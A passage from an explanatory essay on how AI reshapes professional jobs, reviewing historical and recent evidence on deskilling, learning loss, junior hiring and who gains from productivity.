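| Work recombined | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| AI chains with human checks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

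In the last row, AI does eight of the twelve steps, and each of the two people does two, including the checks. Each person now does fewer steps but is responsible for twice as many. A researcher who counted the tasks in the job advert could conclude that the job had shrunk or that it had grown, depending on how the employer had worded it, so a study would need to record both what people do and what they are responsible for.

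A study of whether AI splits up or recombines jobs would need a fair comparison. A bank could introduce AI at randomly chosen branches and follow all its branches for at least two or three years, since employers are slow to redraw jobs. The study should record the length of each hand-off and the pay for each job, because in the model these determine whether jobs are split up or recombined. If hand-offs became much shorter and more people worked on each case, that would suggest that AI was mainly making coordination easier. If hand-offs took as long as before but happened less often, AI had more likely made it easier for one person to do several kinds of work.

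Ordinary logs may not be enough for this, because they can attribute a step to an employee's account without showing whether the employee or an agent did it. The bank would have to mark the agent's steps separately and record which of them a person had looked at.

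## Is professional skill being lost, and who gains?

A loan officer whose job has grown from three steps to six may have learned new skills, or she may be approving an AI agent's work on subjects she has never understood. Her job could require more skill even as she becomes less skilled, and neither change determines what happens to her pay. The longest record of how machines affect skill and wages comes from factories.

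### Factories

Braverman thought that industrial employers stripped most workers of skill, and the history of Britain's handloom weavers partly supports him. The weavers did well at first, because the spinning machines of the 1770s made yarn plentiful, and many displaced spinners took up weaving at home. Power looms arrived about a generation later, and each could make more cloth than 10 to 20 hand weavers. The new factories needed few workers. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers*, English handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Factory workers' pay stayed at about 120 pence for decades.

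The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that machinery could make workers redundant and worse off.

Weavers prospered while plentiful yarn made weaving the bottleneck in making cloth. People who check AI's drafts are now in a similar position, and they could lose it, as the weavers did, if machines learn to do the checking.

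Other British workers also waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen called this gap "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Allen's explanation is that new technology first raised profits, which owners reinvested until there was enough equipment to raise wages too. The length of the pause depends on how historians measure the cost of living, and some estimates show wages rising earlier.

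The best evidence on individual tasks comes from a survey that the US Commissioner of Labor published in 1899. It compared hand and machine production of more than 600 manufactured articles, listing each operation, who did it and how long it took. The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode digitised the survey. They found that steam or another source of power drove about half of the operations in machine production, but that this explained only a quarter to a third of machine production's advantage over hand production in output per worker. Finer division of labour and larger volumes also mattered a great deal. Powered machines lowered the skill that the work required only modestly, and dividing the work lowered it more.

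Later factories, by contrast, needed workers with more skill. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz studied American manufacturing from 1909 to 1940, when factories were switching to electricity from power stations. Industries that used more electricity and more equipment per worker employed better-educated production workers and paid them more. A chemical plant that runs continuously needs fewer people to carry materials and more who can read a manual and repair a pump.

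Mechanisation first replaced craftsmen with machine minders and later replaced many of the minders with technicians. The gains in skill often went to a later generation, so they did not help people who were weavers in 1820.

### Novices with the tool

Research on AI and skill covers three effects that are easy to confuse. People may perform better while using AI, learn less because they used it, or lose abilities they already had.

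Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats. Agents who had it resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes that the least experienced gained most. The best agents worked slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. The researchers think the software learned the best agents' habits and its suggestions spread them to the rest.

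The assistant ran on an early version of GPT-3, which is several generations old. ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this literature, argues that the assistants of 2023 narrowed the gap between novices and experts, while the agents of 2026 tend to widen it. In Anthropic's records of coding sessions, people who knew the subject of a task succeeded more often, which fits this argument. A plausible reason is that a support worker with a suggested reply only has to decide whether to send it, while someone directing an autonomous agent has to say what they want and notice when the result is wrong.

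### Do learners learn less?

In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), the most direct test on professionals, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with a programming library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, and the biggest gap was on finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

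The results varied a lot with how people used the assistant, as Anthropic reports.

| How participants used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
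| Took the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach. The keenest engineers may have asked more questions and might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A second group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that this group's practice scores rose by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm to their exam results.

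AI assistance can do harm very quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that gave the solution if they typed "answer?". Once the assistant was removed, those who had used it did worse and gave up sooner than the others.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain is only marginally distinguishable from chance. Cheating could explain about a fifth of the earlier gain, because more of the AI group broke the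 rules on the first test.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in unaided performance. Many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is better evidence of what AI can do for learners than of what happens when a busy junior gets an ordinary chatbot.

The other complication is that the undergraduates all had the same 35 minutes, whereas most people use AI partly to finish sooner. Students without AI went from 30.6 to 56.3 per cent on the test, a gain of 25.7 points, and AI added 7.2 points to that gain. If learning is proportional to time, a student who used AI to cut study time by more than about a fifth would learn less than one who studied for the full 35 minutes without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found a similar pattern in millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform.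 After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve and did worse on supervised tests of the same material, while their unsupervised scores rose.

Performance with AI is therefore a poor guide to skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board game players with AI help finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without help. The players who did best with AI tended to do worse without it. An employer who promotes juniors based on their AI-assisted work could easily promote the wrong ones.

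Practice over years may follow the same pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete. Users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those good enough to reach the main international contests, which ban AI. People who will have to compete without AI have a reason to use it as a coach.

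### Experts out of practice

The study that critics of AI cite most often concerns colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

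Critics pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The rate with AI was about 25 per cent, which was also below the original rate without it. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the rate with AI should have been higher than the original rate. Something else, perhaps workload or a different mix of patients, probably accounts for part of the fall. The study is a good reason to run a trial in which some doctors never get the AI, but it is weak evidence that three months of assistance erodes the skill of doctors with twenty years' practice.

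*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is a registered plan for a trial of that kind, which would randomise patent lawyers' access to an AI drafting tool. The lawyers would draft patent claims and critique existing drafts, at the start and again three months later, and raters who didn't know who had used AI would score the work. Google, whose patent work the lawyers' firms do, supplied some of the researchers and wanted its product to be used.

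The results cover 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter. With the tool, the quality of their work rose by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, and juniors gained most. When the lawyers then worked without it, those who had used AI still outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations. Nearly all of this advantage came from senior lawyers, who were 0.45 ahead. Juniors who had used AI had more good results and more poor ones than the control group, with no clear gain on average.

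This is the strongest evidence on skilled professionals, and it contradicts the idea that experts quickly lose their skills. It also suggests that an expert can learn from an AI draft because she can tell which parts are good. A junior who can't do that may copy the bad parts too. But the lawyers kept writing and critiquing claims throughout, and three months is too short to show much about what happens to someone who stops drafting for ten years.

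A similar trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota compared using AI from the start with using it only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* that using AI early helped students in later work without it, but that revising with AI sometimes made the stronger writers' work worse. The tasks were more structured than much of legal practice.

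Losing a skill matters less if the tool that replaces it is always available and always right. Forgetting long division, for example, doesn't make someone a worse doctor. The loss matters when professionals are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes, because they need the fading skill to do so. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study lost most in this kind of skill, the ability to work out why code fails.

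### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The skill level of a job can also change without anyone learning or forgetting anything. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that looked similar around 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, and inventory clerks tracked stock and calculated prices. After computers took over much of both jobs, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

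They argue that software removed the accounting clerks' easy tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, software removed the hard part and left counting and stacking. Many more people qualified, and the competition pushed pay down. Even so, employment of inventory clerks grew so much that their total pay more than doubled, while total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent.

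Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how much expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. Vocabulary is a rough measure, since some difficult work, such as persuading people, has plain descriptions, but the pattern held whether an occupation gained or lost tasks overall.

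The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but the core skill of an editorial assistant.

Legal research is an example. For a partner, writing a memo on the case law is a distraction from advising clients. If AI writes it, the partner's remaining work is harder on average, fewer people can do it, and partners' pay should rise. For a first-year associate, the memo is often the most demanding part of the week. Without it, the job consists of easier tasks, and the framework predicts lower pay and easier entry. This prediction assumes the firm still needs somebody for those tasks. If AI can do them as well, the associate's job disappears.

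Experiments in which novices gain most from AI are poor evidence that it will help junior staff. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments give juniors and seniors the same task, while in a real firm the juniors do the routine, text-based tasks that AI does best.

AI could make translation easier or harder to enter, depending on the text. For a washing machine manual, AI now does the hard part, writing fluent sentences in another language. If the buyer can accept a few clumsy phrases, anyone who reads both languages can correct the draft, so more people will compete for the work and its price will fall. For a contract or a poem, AI does the dictionary work and leaves the translator with the choices that could cause a lawsuit or ruin a line, which fewer people can make well. The framework predicts that translators will split into two occupations, one easier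 to enter than the old one and one harder.

Professional translators earned 16 per cent more per minute when they used more advanced AI models, according to an experiment cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. They keep that gain only as long as the price of a job stays the same, and agencies already tend to pay less for correcting a machine draft than for translating from scratch.

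### Fewer junior jobs

The most detailed figures on hiring come from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could help with, then tracks employment by age.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and base pay hardly moved.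 The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of working alongside it.

Government data show the same pattern. The US Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed also linked AI exposure to lower employment, but only among younger workers, and thought AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly.

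Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, partly predates ChatGPT, and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the Census data, hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which weakens the AI explanation because few firms could have replaced a junior analyst with the chatbot of late 2022. The same paper attributes up to a quarter of the fall in early-career employment to changes in interest rates.

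Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* makes the sharpest criticism. Hiring slowed more than six months before generative AI could plausibly have affected it, and a group as narrow as ages 22 to 25 shrinks automatically when hiring slows, because its members keep turning 26. For example, a firm might have 400 staff in this group, 100 of each age, and replace those who turn 26 with new 22-year-olds. If it cuts hiring by a fifth and keeps it there, the group shrinks by 20 a year, reaching 320 after four years. One drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a gap that widened every year until 2026.

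Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the continued widening as evidence against explanations based on interest rates, which peaked long ago. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a single drop can keep widening the gap for some time. That effect should have ended by 2027, so a gap still growing then would be much harder to explain without AI.

Other studies find little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among new American graduates from June to August 2026, when most of them start looking for work. The rate was no higher than usual for summer, and had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result.

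These findings don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a hotel manager counts as employed, and employment of young people in less exposed jobs did grow. She loses training and perhaps pay, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure. Surveys of current workers miss this loss too, because people can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised. When the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had 1,250 Americans surveyed in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 per cent said it had helped them advance, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

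Studies comparing firms that buy AI with firms that don't conflict on whether it reduces junior hiring. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption at the firms that spent most on AI. Fan cites another that found firms hired fewer juniors after adopting it. Neither result isolates the effect of AI, because firms choose when to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI and hire graduates for the same reason, and one under pressure may buy it to cut costs.

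### Who trains the next experts?

If firms do hire fewer junior staff, they may run short of senior staff later. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before it existed, and may not outlast those experts.

Economists have begun to model the problem. Routine work has paid for training, because a trainee does useful but dull work while learning from the people around her. Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm $100,000 a year in salary and supervision, and her routine work is worth the same amount, so training her costs the firm nothing overall. If AI can do that work for $10,000, the firm now loses $90,000 a year on her. It could recover the money once she is an expert. But if half of all trainees leave when they qualify, then for every year of training, each one who stays has to be worth $180,000 more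 to the firm than an expert hired from a rival, so every firm would prefer that its rivals did the training.

The market could correct this. A shortage of experts would raise their pay, and trainees might then accept lower salaries, or pay fees, to become experts themselves. That would favour people whose parents can support them. Professions can also require training or share its cost, and American hospitals already receive public money for training junior doctors. None of these responses works quickly. If a shortage appears in 2035, people who start work then won't be consultants with ten years' experience until 2045.

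AI may also make training cheaper. In most of the learning experiments, people worked alone for an hour or less, and the results were best when the software acted as a tutor. A firm could have its juniors draft first and then ask AI for criticism, though it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for. But the junior patent lawyers had three months with a good tool and proper instruction and still didn't reliably improve.

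Some people doubt that the missing experts will matter, because models that keep improving as fast as they have may be able to do the senior work before today's seniors retire. Firms that stop training now are in effect betting on this. If models don't improve enough, these firms will have too few people who can tell which of the models' drafts are wrong.

### Who gets the gain?

A saving in labour can go to clients as lower prices, to owners as profit or to workers as pay. Ford shared his with buyers through cheaper cars and with workers through higher pay. In Britain before 1840, according to Allen, profits grew as a share of national income instead.

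Who gains in a professional firm depends largely on how the firm charges. In the invented legal matter from earlier, an expert and a clerk cost $1,440, and the expert with software costs $800. The client gets the $640 saving immediately if the firm bills for hours at cost, but under a fixed fee the firm keeps it until a competitor cuts its price. The expert gets a share only if she is hard to replace, and the clerk gets none.

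How easily newcomers can enter a market probably matters more. Readers seem to have gained from AI-assisted books at the expense of authors. According to UX Tigers, which describes an analysis of more than two million Upwork contracts, clients now give less weight to freelancers' credentials and reputation. This helps good newcomers and reduces an advantage that established freelancers spent years building.

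For young employees, the evidence so far shows fewer jobs at much the same pay. Under Autor and Thompson's framework, pay should rise if AI is raising the skill these jobs require, and employment should rise if AI is lowering it. The payroll data show neither. Falling demand for juniors fits better, with employers cutting hiring before salaries, as they often do in recessions. If so, starting pay should weaken next, and the Census paper did find slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries.

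Autor and Thompson expect AI to create new kinds of expertise, as computers created web designers and data scientists, but they warn that the people who acquire it are usually not the ones whose skills have lost their value. Some existing professionals are well protected. American radiologists are still very well paid, probably in part because Medicare requires a physician to read every scan and qualifying takes more than a decade. Novelists have no such protection, because anyone can publish a novel.
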